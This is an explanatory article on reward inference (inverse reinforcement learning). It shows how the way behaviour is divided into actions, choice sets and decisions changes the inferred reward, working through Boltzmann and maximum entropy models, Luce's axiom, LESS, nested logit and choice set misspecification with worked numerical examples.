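# How the granularity of action descriptions shapes what reward learning infers

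## Reward inference and the levels at which behaviour can be described

Reward inference, called inverse reinforcement learning in most of the technical literature, means working out what someone wants from a record of what they did. The record, called a demonstration, is a sequence of states and usually actions. A learning program looks for a reward function, a rule that assigns numbers to situations or acts, under which the recorded behaviour makes sense as an attempt to collect high numbers. Biologists have used the method to study animals, and engineers use it where the objective of a task is hard to write down by hand. How accurate the inferred reward must be depends on what it is for, as Skalse and Abate point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A wrong reward is acceptable for a robot that only has to copy a behaviour, provided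 the copy is good, but not for someone who wants to know the demonstrator's actual preferences.

The inferred reward depends on how the observer divides the behaviour into units. The size of those units, called granularity, ranges from a single time step to a whole task.

Suppose a camera records a person crossing a kitchen, taking a mug from a shelf and carrying it towards the kettle. An engineer can describe this as joint movements, listing the degrees of rotation at the shoulder and elbow thirty times a second. Each entry is a primitive action, the smallest action in the model, and lasts one time step. The alternatives at each step are slightly different joint angles, so an observer using this description learns about effort, smoothness and how far the person likes to keep their elbow from the hot kettle.

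The same footage can also be described as a reach, a grasp and a lift. These are motor primitives, short reusable movements made of many primitive actions. At this level the alternatives include gripping the rim instead of the handle, so the observer might conclude that the person wants a secure hold. A coarser description is "get a mug", which names a subgoal, an intermediate state that the person is aiming at. The alternatives now include fetching a glass or a bowl, so the person seems to value having a mug. An even coarser description is "make tea rather than coffee", a task-level choice between whole courses of action. Under this description, the mug has no value of its own and any clean cup would do. The footage is only weak evidence for it, though, because someone making coffee would have fetched the same mug.

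All of these descriptions are true. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, describe similar levels for a traveller, who decides whether to go at all, whether to fly or drive, whether to call a taxi, and eventually which muscles to contract to lift the telephone. This makes inference hard for an observer, because the levels do not match one to one. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, a system that teaches a robot arm from one to three demonstrations, stress that one task can produce many action sequences and that one action sequence can serve many tasks.

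### Rewards, policies and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, and "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Reward inference uses the same setting, but the reward function is unknown.

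A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after three steps of delay counts as 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward a person can expect after taking that action now and following some policy from then on:

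$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = E\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s, a, \text{ then } \pi\right]$$

Q*, the optimal Q-value, assumes the best possible policy afterwards.

Reward and Q-value are easy to confuse, and much of what follows depends on the difference. Suppose a finished cup of tea has a reward of 10, everything else has a reward of zero, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the tea is three steps of delay away, opening the cupboard has a Q* of 7.29 because it leads to the tea, even though its own reward is zero. Wandering to the window first adds two steps, which lowers the value to 5.90.

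Authors differ on what a reward can depend on. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make it depend on the state alone, arguing that observers usually have little information about the value of actions and would overfit. Skalse and Abate let it depend on the state, the action and the next state. Some authors also omit discounting and sum rewards up to a fixed last step, as Murphy (2025) does in the opening definition of *Reinforcement Learning*.

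### From choices to rewards

To reason backwards from behaviour, the learner needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The simplest assumes perfect choice, but people make mistakes. The common alternative is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an alternative grows with the exponential of its value:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}$$

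Here R is a candidate reward function and β measures how reliably the person picks the better alternative. In the kitchen, where the only choices are the cupboard and the window, the person opens the cupboard half the time at β = 0, about 80% of the time at β = 1, and about 98% of the time at β = 3. Only differences between Q-values matter, since adding the same amount to all of them does not change the probabilities.

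A demonstration contains many choices. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person's policy does not change over time or with earlier events, which lets them multiply the probabilities of the separate steps. Bayes' rule then turns the product into a probability for each reward function, given a demonstration D:

$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(R)\,\prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, R)}{P(D)}$$

P(R) is the prior, the probability the learner assigns to R before seeing any demonstrations. The full probability of the demonstration includes the transition probabilities, but they appear in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule and cancel, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The denominators of the Boltzmann formula do not cancel, because their Q-values change with R. Each is a sum over the choice set, the alternatives that the learner assumes the person chose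 from, and near-duplicates in that set can distort the sum. The description of behaviour therefore affects the calculation at every decision, because it determines what is in the choice set.

Suppose a learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses, "wants tea" and "wants coffee". The person is equally likely to fetch a mug under both, so seeing them fetch one leaves the odds at one to one. The person then reaches for a tea bag rather than the coffee jar beside it. If the tea bag's Q-value is 2 higher than the jar's under "wants tea" and 2 lower under "wants coffee", then with β = 1 the probability of this choice is 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.12 under the second. The learner's probability for "wants tea" therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.88, entirely because of the reach for the tea bag.

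Behaviour often isn't enough to identify a single reward. Ramachandran and Amir give a four-state example in which at least three very different rewards explain the same policy, so they keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing a single best one. A reward of zero everywhere even makes any behaviour optimal. The inferred reward therefore also depends on the prior. For planning problems, they suggest a prior under which most states have low rewards and a few have high ones, which amounts to a guess that people care about a handful of goals.

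### Maximum entropy inference

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the exponential on whole paths. They describe a path by counts of its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and they require the model to produce the same average counts as the demonstrator. Many probability distributions over paths would satisfy that. They choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that adds no further preference between paths, and when actions have certain outcomes it takes a familiar form:

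$$P(\text{path} \mid R) = \frac{\exp(\text{total reward along the path})}{Z}$$

Z is the sum of the same exponential over all the paths under consideration. Two paths with equal reward always get equal probability.

The Boltzmann model over actions can assign different probabilities to equally good routes, which Ziebart and colleagues show with three such routes from A to B. At the first fork, one road becomes route 3, and the other later splits into routes 1 and 2. A Boltzmann driver chooses at each fork, and so takes route 3 half the time and routes 1 and 2 a quarter of the time each. On the way back, the percentages change because the forks are in different places. A maximum entropy driver takes each route a third of the time.

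The models differ because they value the future differently. Skalse and Abate describe maximum causal entropy, a later version for uncertain environments, in which the person again chooses action by action with a Boltzmann-type formula. The formula uses a "soft" Q-value instead of Q*, replacing the value of the best next action with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over all next actions. A road that leads to several good continuations therefore gets a bonus. In the example, without discounting and with the entropy term at weight 1, the road that splits gains log 2. The exponential turns that into two-to-one odds in its favour at the first fork, so each route has a probability of one third.

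The difference was modest but statistically significant on real driving data. Ziebart and colleagues fitted both models to GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, then predicted the routes of withheld trips from their start and end points. The maximum entropy model's predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the true routes, compared with 77.3% for the action-based model.

### Options

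So far every action has lasted one time step. Sutton and colleagues introduced options to lift that restriction, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents them as the most widely used formalism for extended actions. An option is a routine that a planner can choose as if it were one action. It has three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the routine can start;
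- a policy, which selects actions while the routine runs;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

The option "get a mug" can start wherever a mug is within reach. Its policy reaches, grasps and lifts, and the option stops with probability 1 once the mug is in the hand. A subgoal is the state in which an option is meant to stop. Options can select other options, so "make tea" can contain "get a mug".

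A primitive action is also an option. Its initiation set is every state where the action is available, its policy picks that action with probability 1, and its termination condition is 1 everywhere, so it always ends after exactly one step. Reward inference can therefore compare single actions and longer behaviours on the same scale. The Q-value of an option is the discounted reward collected while it runs and afterwards, and a modeller can use it in the Boltzmann formula in place of an action's Q-value, as *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) does. The choice set in that paper can include both a single step north and a drive across town.

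However, the observer sees only states and primitive actions, not options. Someone raising a hand in front of an open cupboard may be getting a mug or a plate, and their next movement depends on which option they are following. Sutton and colleagues note that the behaviour of a person who follows multi-step options is usually not Markov at the level of primitive actions, even if each option and the choice among options are Markov. This violates the assumption behind the step-by-step product in Bayes' rule. A flat model still makes that assumption, because it treats every decision as a choice among primitive actions, with no options or subgoals.

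### Planning units, modelling units and reward units

"Granularity" can mean three different things in reward learning, and people who argue about the right level of description quickly misunderstand each other if they use the word differently.

Planning units are the pieces of behaviour that the demonstrator actually decided on. They are a fact about the person that the learner can only infer. There is good reason to think they are often larger than single movements. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that people break tasks into subgoals to reduce the computation needed for planning while still doing the task well. They tested this with 806 participants and 30 randomly sampled graphs. A subway journey shows how larger units could simplify planning. *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway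 Network* measures the complexity of a flat plan by the number of stations left to pass, and that of a hierarchical plan by the number of context changes left to make. By these measures, a journey of twelve stations with one change has a complexity of twelve as a flat plan and one as a hierarchical plan.

Modelling units are the alternatives to which the learner's behavioural model assigns probabilities. The learner's designer chooses them, and they determine the term P(a | s, R) in Bayes' rule, including that term's denominator.

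Reward units are the things that the inferred reward function assigns numbers to, such as joint torques, grid cells, miles of motorway or finished drinks. The designer also chooses these units, and they determine which reward functions the learner can consider and the prior probability of each.

The units used to model behaviour and the units used to define reward can vary independently. The taxi study by Ziebart and colleagues models drivers as choosing among whole routes through a network of over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions at intersections, but its reward consists of weights on 22 features of roads and turns. Zandonati and colleagues use two sizes of modelling unit at once. Their system applies one Boltzmann model to the choice of a plan, such as "pick the cup, place it on the table", and another to the continuous motion that carries out the plan. It expresses the inferred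 intent in a third form, a short program of goals, ordered subgoals and constraints. In one such program, the robot must put whatever utensils are present into the pot, upright and in order of size.

All three kinds of unit differ in a small simulated world that Cundy and Filan use, where the planning units are known because the researchers built the driver. A taxi moves on a five-by-five grid with four landmarks, picks up a passenger at one and delivers them to another. Delivery gives a reward of 20 and each move normally carries a penalty of 1, but up to five cells can be entered without penalty, perhaps because they have little traffic. The driver plans partly in routines such as "go to this cell", where the cell need not be a landmark. Cundy and Filan imagine a driver who reaches landmark B by driving to a workplace just east of it and then going one cell west. A flat learner watching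 this driver models single moves north, east, south and west. The reward it infers is a list of the penalty-free cells, drawn from about 6.7 million candidate lists.

| Kind of unit | In the taxi world |
|---|---|
| Planning | Routines such as "go to this cell", alongside single moves |
| Modelling, for a flat learner | Single moves |
| Reward | Grid cells that are free to enter |

The driver passes through the cell by the workplace out of habit. A flat learner doesn't model habits, so it can explain the detour only as random error or by inferring that cells along it carry no penalty. Reward inference for planners who use routines has to correct this mistake.

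*ACC representations of reward-driven motivation over hierarchically-organized behavior* (Foinikianaki, Ikink and colleagues, 2025) returns to tea and coffee, with a reward that is known because the experimenters paid it. Fifty people played baristas while in a brain scanner. On each trial they made five choices from three pictures: an ingredient, a utensil, the other ingredient, a utensil again, and the finished drink. Half earned €1 for every correct tea and nothing for coffee, and for the other half the payments were reversed.

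A learner that attached rewards to single button presses would infer that people value spoons, because the rules required the spoon at both utensil steps for both drinks, even though the spoon itself paid nothing. A learner that treated every trial as a choice between drinks would see 36 paid and 36 unpaid trials per participant and wrongly infer indifference between a drink worth €1 and one worth nothing. A cue assigned the drink at the start of each trial, so participants could show their preference only in how carefully they pressed the buttons. People do perform better on the paid drink, as the Boltzmann model predicts, since a wrong press costs more when €1 depends on it. Recovering the payment rule here therefore requires a coarse reward unit, the finished drink, and a fine modelling unit, the single press.

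## The alternatives the demonstrator is assumed to have had

An observer sees the path a person took and has to guess which other paths they could have taken. If a modeller splits one of those alternatives into several finer ones, the sum in the Boltzmann denominator gains terms, and the reward that best explains the behaviour changes.

Suppose someone can walk round a table on the left or on the right, and likes both ways equally. With two alternatives, the model gives each a probability of one half. A modeller might instead divide the right-hand route into three: close to the table, near the wall, and in between. All four paths are still equally good, but the probability of going left is now one quarter.

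Reward inference runs this calculation backwards. If people go left with frequency p, and the modeller describes the right side as m paths of equal value, the inferred value of left relative to any one right-hand path is

$$v_{\text{left}} - v_{\text{right}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln m\right]$$

The first term depends on the behaviour and the second only on the description. If people go left half the time, the first term is zero. With β = 1, the learner infers no preference when m = 1 and a preference of 1.10 for left when m = 3. Describing behaviour in single time steps makes m grow quickly. Someone crossing an open grid to a point five cells east and five cells north can order their moves in 252 ways, and ln 252 is about 5.5.

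Researchers have not settled on one choice set for demonstrations. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) both use reward-rational choice, a framework that treats every kind of human feedback as a Boltzmann choice from a set. In the first paper, the demonstrator chooses among all possible trajectories. In the second, the demonstrator chooses among the available actions at every step, so a demonstration contains one decision per step instead of a single decision.

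### Luce's axiom and Debreu's buses

The Boltzmann formula rests on an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. It holds that the odds between two alternatives do not depend on what else is on offer. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) gives a precise version: the probability of choosing an item from a large set, given that the choice falls within some smaller subset, equals the probability of choosing it from that subset alone. Luce showed that anyone who obeys the axiom behaves as if each alternative had a fixed positive number v, with

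$$P(i) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}$$

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) obtains the Boltzmann model of paths from this rule by setting v to the exponential of a path's reward.

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's rule in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, retell his objection with a yellow bus, a red bus and a train. A traveller who doesn't care about the colour of the bus might choose each option half the time from any pair, yet choose the train more often than either bus when all three are available. Luce's rule cannot produce this pattern. Because the choices between pairs are fifty-fifty, the rule must give all three vehicles the same number, so each has a probability of one third. Econometricians call this the duplicates problem.

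Purdue University's *Nested logit lecture* points out that a choice model of this kind with only two outcomes can never violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so a learner whose coarse description gives the demonstrator only two options avoids the problem. It arises when the modeller splits one of the two options into more detailed actions. Some methods rule this out by assumption. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021), for instance, assumes that no two actions available in a state lead to the same next state, because its calculations treat the values of different actions as independent.

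Debreu's objection also applies to maximum entropy inference, which gives the three routes in Ziebart and colleagues' example equal probability, although two of them share their first road. This seems right if those two then run through different parts of town. If they differ only in one side street, they resemble the two buses, and it is more plausible to give the third route a higher probability, as the action-based model does, though it does so only because of where the forks are.

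### A choice between left and right

Bobu and colleagues tested whether similar alternatives affect people as the Boltzmann model predicts. They recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. Participants saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and were told to choose a short path from start to goal that avoided the obstacle. The control group saw two mirror-image paths of equal length, one on the left and one on the right, and a longer path through the obstacle that served as the attention check. The other group saw the same paths plus two more on the right, which matched the original right-hand path in length, colour and number of turns.

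The control group was necessary because people may care about things the instructions leave out, such as how close they pass to the obstacle. In that group, 47.5% went left. If the relative value of the two sides stays the same, the Boltzmann model predicts that the extra paths will reduce this to 0.475 / (0.475 + 3 × 0.525), or 23%. A model that counts the three right-hand paths as one still predicts 47.5%. In the group with the extra paths, 15 of 37 people (41%) went left. This differs significantly from 23% (p < 0.05) but not from 47.5% (p = 0.4).

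Suppose a learner is given only the second group's choices and uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1. If it describes the choice as left or right, the value of left is ln(0.41/0.59), or about −0.36, a mild preference for the right. If it lists all four paths, the value is ln(3 × 0.41/0.59), or about +0.73, so the learner infers from the same choices that people prefer the left path to any path on the right.

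| Choices | Description | Inferred value of left |
|---|---|---|
| 41% left | Two routes | −0.36 |
| 41% left | Four paths | +0.73 |
| 47.5% left (control) | Two paths | −0.10 |

With so few participants, each of these values has a standard error of about 0.3, so −0.36 is compatible with both −0.10 and no preference. But the gap between the first two rows is exactly ln 3 and would not shrink with more participants.

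If the control group's preference is correct, the three right-hand paths together attracted as many people as about 1.3 distinct paths would have, so people did not treat them as exactly one option, either. Participants also favoured the path that kept furthest to the right, which neither model predicts. They chose from a few paths drawn on a screen, where the cluster on the right was easy to see, whereas someone moving a robot arm by hand is not shown a set of alternatives.

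### Counting similar paths together

Bobu and colleagues propose a model called LESS ("Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"). It starts from the attribute rule of Gul and colleagues, in which a person first chooses an attribute and then an option that has it. Suppose "bus" has a value of 3 and "train" a value of 2, and there are three buses of different colours. The person chooses "bus" with probability 3/5 and then picks each bus with probability 1/3, so each bus has a probability of 0.2 and the train 0.4. Repainting or adding buses does not change the train's probability.

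Paths rarely share an attribute exactly, so LESS replaces shared attributes with a degree of similarity:

$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp\left(R(\phi(\xi))\right)}{\int s(\phi(\xi), \bar{\xi})\, d\bar{\xi}}$$

Here ξ is a path, φ(ξ) is its list of features, such as length and distance from an obstacle, and s measures how similar two paths are. The integral adds up a path's similarity to every path in the set, so it measures how crowded the feature space is around that path. Three near-identical paths each have a crowding of about 3, and together they have the weight of one path.

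The similarity measure is a bell curve over the distance between two paths' features. Its width, the bandwidth σ, determines how close two paths must be to count as alike. Suppose four equally good paths have positions 0, 10, 10.5 and 11 on a single feature. With σ = 0.1, every path counts as distinct and the first has a probability of 25%, as in the Boltzmann model. With σ = 2, the last three count as nearly the same path, and the first path's probability rises to 49%. With σ = 100, all four count as alike, so the correction lowers their weights equally and the first path is back at 25%. Choosing σ is therefore the same decision as choosing between a two-route and a four-path description.

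Bobu and colleagues set σ automatically by choosing the width that makes the sampled paths most probable under a smooth density fitted to them. Their published formula includes each path's similarity to itself, which grows without limit as σ shrinks, so a working version has to omit that term or restrict the range of σ. The automatic choice also depends only on how the paths are spread out, not on whether the demonstrator sees them as alike.

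They then tested reward inference in a simulated grid with two objects, where demonstrators differed in how close to each object they preferred to pass. Some demonstrators chose paths using the Boltzmann model and others using LESS, with 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each. The learner gave the true reward a significantly higher probability when its model matched the demonstrator's. LESS is therefore the better model for inference only if people choose as it predicts, and the evidence that they do comes from the study with 37 people in its key condition.

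The simulation also showed how crowding distorts Boltzmann inference. A path in a crowded region has many good alternatives in the denominator, so it influences the learner's beliefs much less than a path in a sparse region does. In one set of demonstrations, two paths from a crowded region passed near the lower object, and the rest, from a sparse region, kept away from both objects. The Boltzmann learner gave the two almost no weight and confidently inferred that the demonstrator avoids both objects. This happened to be correct, but if the crowded and sparse regions had been reversed, the learner would have been just as confident about the wrong answer. The LESS learner gave weight to all the paths and remained undecided about the lower object.

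A robot arm has too many possible paths to list, so learners estimate the denominator from a random sample. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a seven-jointed arm carrying a coffee mug, keeping the arm close to a table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. For each demonstration, they repeated the inference with ten different samples of paths and measured how much the results disagreed. In the laptop task, LESS gave significantly more consistent results with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but not with 300 or 1,000. The table task showed a similar trend, but in the body task the methods differed only at 1,000 paths.

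When they combined all 12 people's demonstrations, the result reversed and Boltzmann inference was the more consistent method. Their explanation is that a dozen demonstrations will usually include one from a sparse region, and that demonstration then dominates the inference whichever sample the learner draws. The experiment cannot establish whether the more consistent method was also more accurate, because nobody knows the participants' true rewards.

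### Nested choices, and who decides what is similar

Transport economists have a longer-established remedy, the nested choice model or nested logit. The modeller divides the alternatives into groups, and the person chooses a group and then a member of it. Greene, in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, first splits travel into private and public, then into vehicles. Luce's axiom still holds within a group, but a group as a whole competes with the weight

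$$W = \left(\sum_{j \in \text{group}} \exp(V_j/\lambda)\right)^{\lambda}$$

V is the value of a member, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how distinct the members are. A group of m equally good members counts as m^λ alternatives. At λ = 1 this is the ordinary Boltzmann model, and as λ approaches 0 the whole group counts as one alternative.

In the left-right study, the inferred value of left under a nested model is −0.36 + 1.10λ, where a higher λ means the three right-hand paths are more distinct. This value changes sign at λ = 0.33, so a modeller who assumes a slightly higher λ will conclude that people prefer the left. Matching the control group requires a λ of about 0.24. Without the control group, nobody could estimate λ, because one observed percentage cannot determine both how much people like the left and how similar the right-hand paths seem to them.

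Route choice models have versions of this correction for long sequences. Path size logit measures similarity by physical overlap, penalising a route for the roads it shares with other routes. The modeller still has to list the routes, and *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) uses the five shortest for each pair of start and end points. Modelling a trip as a series of choices of the next road removes the need for a list. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review that connects this literature with reward inference, describe a nested version in which the scale of the random variation can differ from road to road. They also warn that analysts do not observe which paths a traveller considered, and that computer-generated choice sets can bias the results unless the estimate corrects for the sampling method.

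Each of these remedies requires a judgement about which alternatives are alike. Gul and colleagues argue that physical resemblance doesn't determine this. Two buses that differ only in colour are duplicates for a traveller who ignores colour, but not for one who cares about it, so whether alternatives are duplicates depends on how the person chooses. They prove that an observer can recover the relevant attributes from choices alone. The proof requires a very rich set of observations, in which the same person chooses from many different menus, but a learner watching demonstrations in one kitchen usually has only one menu.

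Measured similarity can also depend on technical details that seem minor. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (Ahmmed and Tuhin, 2026) studies language models that pick one option from a written list. In a model that scores each option separately, adding five rewordings of a wrong option left accuracy at 57%. Dividing each option's weight by the number of options similar to it raised accuracy to 74%. In another model, the paper compares options by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two options' numerical representations point in the same direction. On the raw representations, rewordings of one option scored 0.984, but different options also scored 0.796, so the paper's default threshold of 0.5 would merge distinct options. Subtracting the average of the options on offer lowered the score for rewordings to 0.193, so the same threshold would miss the duplicates. Subtracting an average computed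 in advance from other options gave 0.931 for rewordings and 0.463 for different options, which fall on either side of the threshold.

Near-duplicate options can change the reward learned from pairwise comparisons, even though each choice set has only two members. Developers of language models often learn rewards this way, by asking people which of two answers is better. If all the comparisons came from one person who followed the Boltzmann model, enough of them would recover that person's reward despite any duplicates. But Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard method is not robust to near-duplicates when people disagree. The fitted reward then ranks each answer by its average win rate against the others in the dataset. Suppose an answer about romance beats one about food 90% of the time and one about art 40% of the time, and art beats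 food 65% of the time. Romance has the higher average, 65% against 62.5% for art. Adding a copy of the romance answer lowers its average to 60%, because it ties with its copy, and art moves ahead with 61.7%.

Procaccia and colleagues produced a similar reversal with descriptions of Paris that a language model wrote and judged. Romance had the highest learned reward before they added near-duplicates to the data, and art had the highest afterward. They built the dataset to expose the problem, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are. Their remedy weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closest to it. This kept the rewards stable, but it requires defining the space of possible answers and a way to measure distance between them.

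Splitting a choice into stages raises a related difficulty. Gul and colleagues extend Luce's rule to decision trees and show that staging makes no difference if every branch ends in a different outcome, but does when several branches end in the same one. For example, a person might choose between tea, coffee and waiting, face the same three options at a second stage, and choose between the two drinks at a third. If they value the drinks equally, they end up with tea half the time. Under the extended rule, removing tea from the last stage raises the overall chance of tea to about 54%, because the person becomes more likely to take it early. Describing actions as small movements creates a lot of this repetition, since many arm movements end with the same mug in the hand.

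### Alternatives the demonstrator never considered

A learner can also assume alternatives that the person never had, or leave out some that they did have. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. A robot that assumes they also saw the cheaper, larger packet beside it will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

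Freedman and colleagues classify these mistakes by how the learner's assumed set relates to the person's real one, and by whether the best option in either set was available to the person. They simulated each class in four 20-by-20 gridworlds, where a robot crosses a field containing lava to reach a goal. Each class had 24 trials with randomly drawn choice sets. They measured regret, the true reward a robot loses by learning with the wrong choice set instead of the right one. Regret is negative when the mistake helps.

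| Class | Learner's assumed set | Best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Lies inside the person's set | In both sets | 0.04 |
| A2 | Contains the person's set | In both sets | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partly overlaps it | In both sets | −0.001 |
| B2 | Contains the person's set | Only in the learner's set | 0.228 |
| B3 | Partly overlaps it | Only in the learner's set | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes did not change the robot's behaviour. Classes A1 and A3 tended to make the learner overconfident, while A2 and B2 tended to make it underconfident.

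The opposite signs for A1 and A2 follow from a theorem. Suppose that one choice set in each pair is the person's and the other is the learner's, with both assignments equally likely. Suppose also that the person would make the same choice from either set. Swapping the sets then turns a loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero. This is an average, so a single mistake can still cause a large loss. The theorem also doesn't cover a designer who always errs in the same direction, because the two assignments are then not equally likely.

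In class B3, the learner can infer the opposite of what the person wants. Freedman and colleagues describe a person with only two paths available, both long and both through lava, who takes the one with slightly less lava. The learner assumes a set that contains this path and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the path that the person rejected. The chosen path is the longest in the learner's set and has the most lava, so the learner infers that the person wants long trips and lava. The highest regret in this class was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2. A learner in B2 is safer because its set also contains the rejected path, and the person's choice between the two is evidence that they dislike lava.

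Most of these experiments used random choice sets, but one, in a fifth gridworld, based the choice set on a plausible human habit. The simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, while the learner assumed the person had also considered a path that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. The person therefore gave a long demonstration that crossed some lava, and the learner treated this as a deliberate rejection of the safer path. This error led to a regret of 0.666.

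The definitions given by Freedman and colleagues also cover a case they do not discuss, in which a person chooses from a few familiar routines while the learner assumes every possible path was available. Every routine produces some path, so the learner's set contains the person's. The case belongs to class A2 if one of the routines produces the best possible path, and to B2 otherwise. B2 becomes more likely as the routines become fewer and coarser, because a few habits will seldom include the best sequence of small movements.

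In a simple example, a person knows two ways across a large kitchen, one of 8 steps past the window and one of 12 steps through the hall. They have never thought of a 6-step path behind the table. Each step has a reward of −1, β is 1, and there is no discounting. The learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the person cares only about steps or that they also get a reward of 4 from passing the window. In fact they care only about steps, so they go past the window. If the learner correctly assumes that they chose between the two paths they know, it learns almost nothing, because both hypotheses predict that choice. The probability that they like the window stays at about 50%. If the learner adds the 6-step path to the choice set, that probability rises to 88%. This is a B2 mistake, in which the learner infers that the person likes the window when they just don't know about the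 shorter path. A learner could make the same mistake about Cundy and Filan's taxi driver, who detours past a workplace out of habit.

The outcome is better if the person's two routines are the 6-step path and the hall. They take the 6-step path, and a learner that wrongly adds the window path to their choice set (an A2 mistake) becomes 88% sure that they care only about steps. That belief is correct, because the person would have rejected the window path if they had thought of it. But the neutrality theorem is no general reassurance about routines. A learner that always assumes every possible path can make the choice set too large but never too small, so its errors cannot cancel.

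Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large choice set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This is a sensible way to avoid inferring the opposite of the truth. But they drew their choice sets from paths that are optimal under at least one candidate reward, which are far fewer than all possible paths. A designer who follows the advice down to the level of single movements also adds many nearly identical paths to the denominator, and then needs a measure of similarity to discount them.

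## How many decisions a demonstration contains

Even if the learner is given the exact set of available paths, it still needs an assumption about how often the person chose between them. Someone who walks ten steps to the kettle may have made a new choice at every step or chosen only once, at the start. The recording is the same in both cases, but the assumption can greatly change the strength of the evidence and the size of the inferred reward.

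### Ten steps as ten pieces of evidence

Suppose a person stands in a corridor, with one possible goal, A, ten steps to the left and another, B, ten steps to the right. Each step costs half a unit of effort, so a step in the wrong direction loses one unit, half for the step itself and half for the step back. Stepping left therefore has a Q-value one unit higher than stepping right if the goal is A, and one unit lower if it is B. With β = 1, the person steps left with probability 0.73 if the goal is A and 0.27 if it is B, so each step left multiplies the odds in favour of A by e, about 2.7. If the learner starts with even odds, ten steps left raise them to e¹⁰, about 22,000 to one, which is a probability of 99.995% that the goal is A.

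That confidence is justified only if the person had ten separate opportunities to go wrong. Suppose instead that they picked a destination once, with the same 27% chance of error, and then walked there without reconsidering. The remaining steps add no evidence, so the odds for the whole walk are 2.7 to one, and the learner should be only 73% sure.

However, a single decision can be stronger evidence than that. If the goal is A, walking to B by mistake and then back to A earns ten units less reward than going straight to A, so a Boltzmann model of one choice between the two destinations again gives odds of e¹⁰. The strength of the evidence depends both on the number of decisions and on whether mistakes become rarer as they lose more reward, which they always do in the Boltzmann model. This is plausible for someone who thinks about the distance before setting off, but less so for someone who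 misremembers where the kettle is, since that error is about as likely at ten steps as at two.

A person who chose afresh at each step with a 27% error rate would take ten steps towards A without turning back only about 4% of the time. A walk with no reversals therefore suggests either that the person is more reliable than β = 1 implies or that they made fewer than ten decisions. A learner that assumes ten decisions and estimates β from the same walk can only infer that the person is more reliable, which makes it even more certain of the goal.

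Cundy and Filan don't fix the number of decisions in advance. Their likelihood has one Boltzmann factor for each routine the driver chose, rather than one for each move, and they add up the probabilities of all sequences of routines that could have produced the recorded moves. The computation grows quickly with the number of moves, because even ten moves can be divided into consecutive blocks in 512 ways.

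### When regrouping the steps makes no difference

When each action has only one possible outcome, a learner using the maximum entropy model of behaviour can count the decisions in a demonstration in any way. This is because the model's distribution over whole paths splits exactly into a probability for each step.

The derivation uses the soft value of a state, which is zero at the end of the task and elsewhere satisfies

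$$V(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp\left(r(s,a) + V(s')\right)$$

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. As Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out, exp(V(s)) is also the denominator of the choice probabilities in state s. With β = 1 and no discounting, the probability of an action is therefore

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left(r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)\right)$$

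Multiplying these probabilities along a path from s₀ to the end adds up the exponents. Each intermediate state's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel:

$$\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = \frac{\exp(\text{total reward along the path})}{\exp(V(s_0))}$$

The denominator exp(V(s₀)) is the sum Z over all paths in the formula of Ziebart and colleagues.

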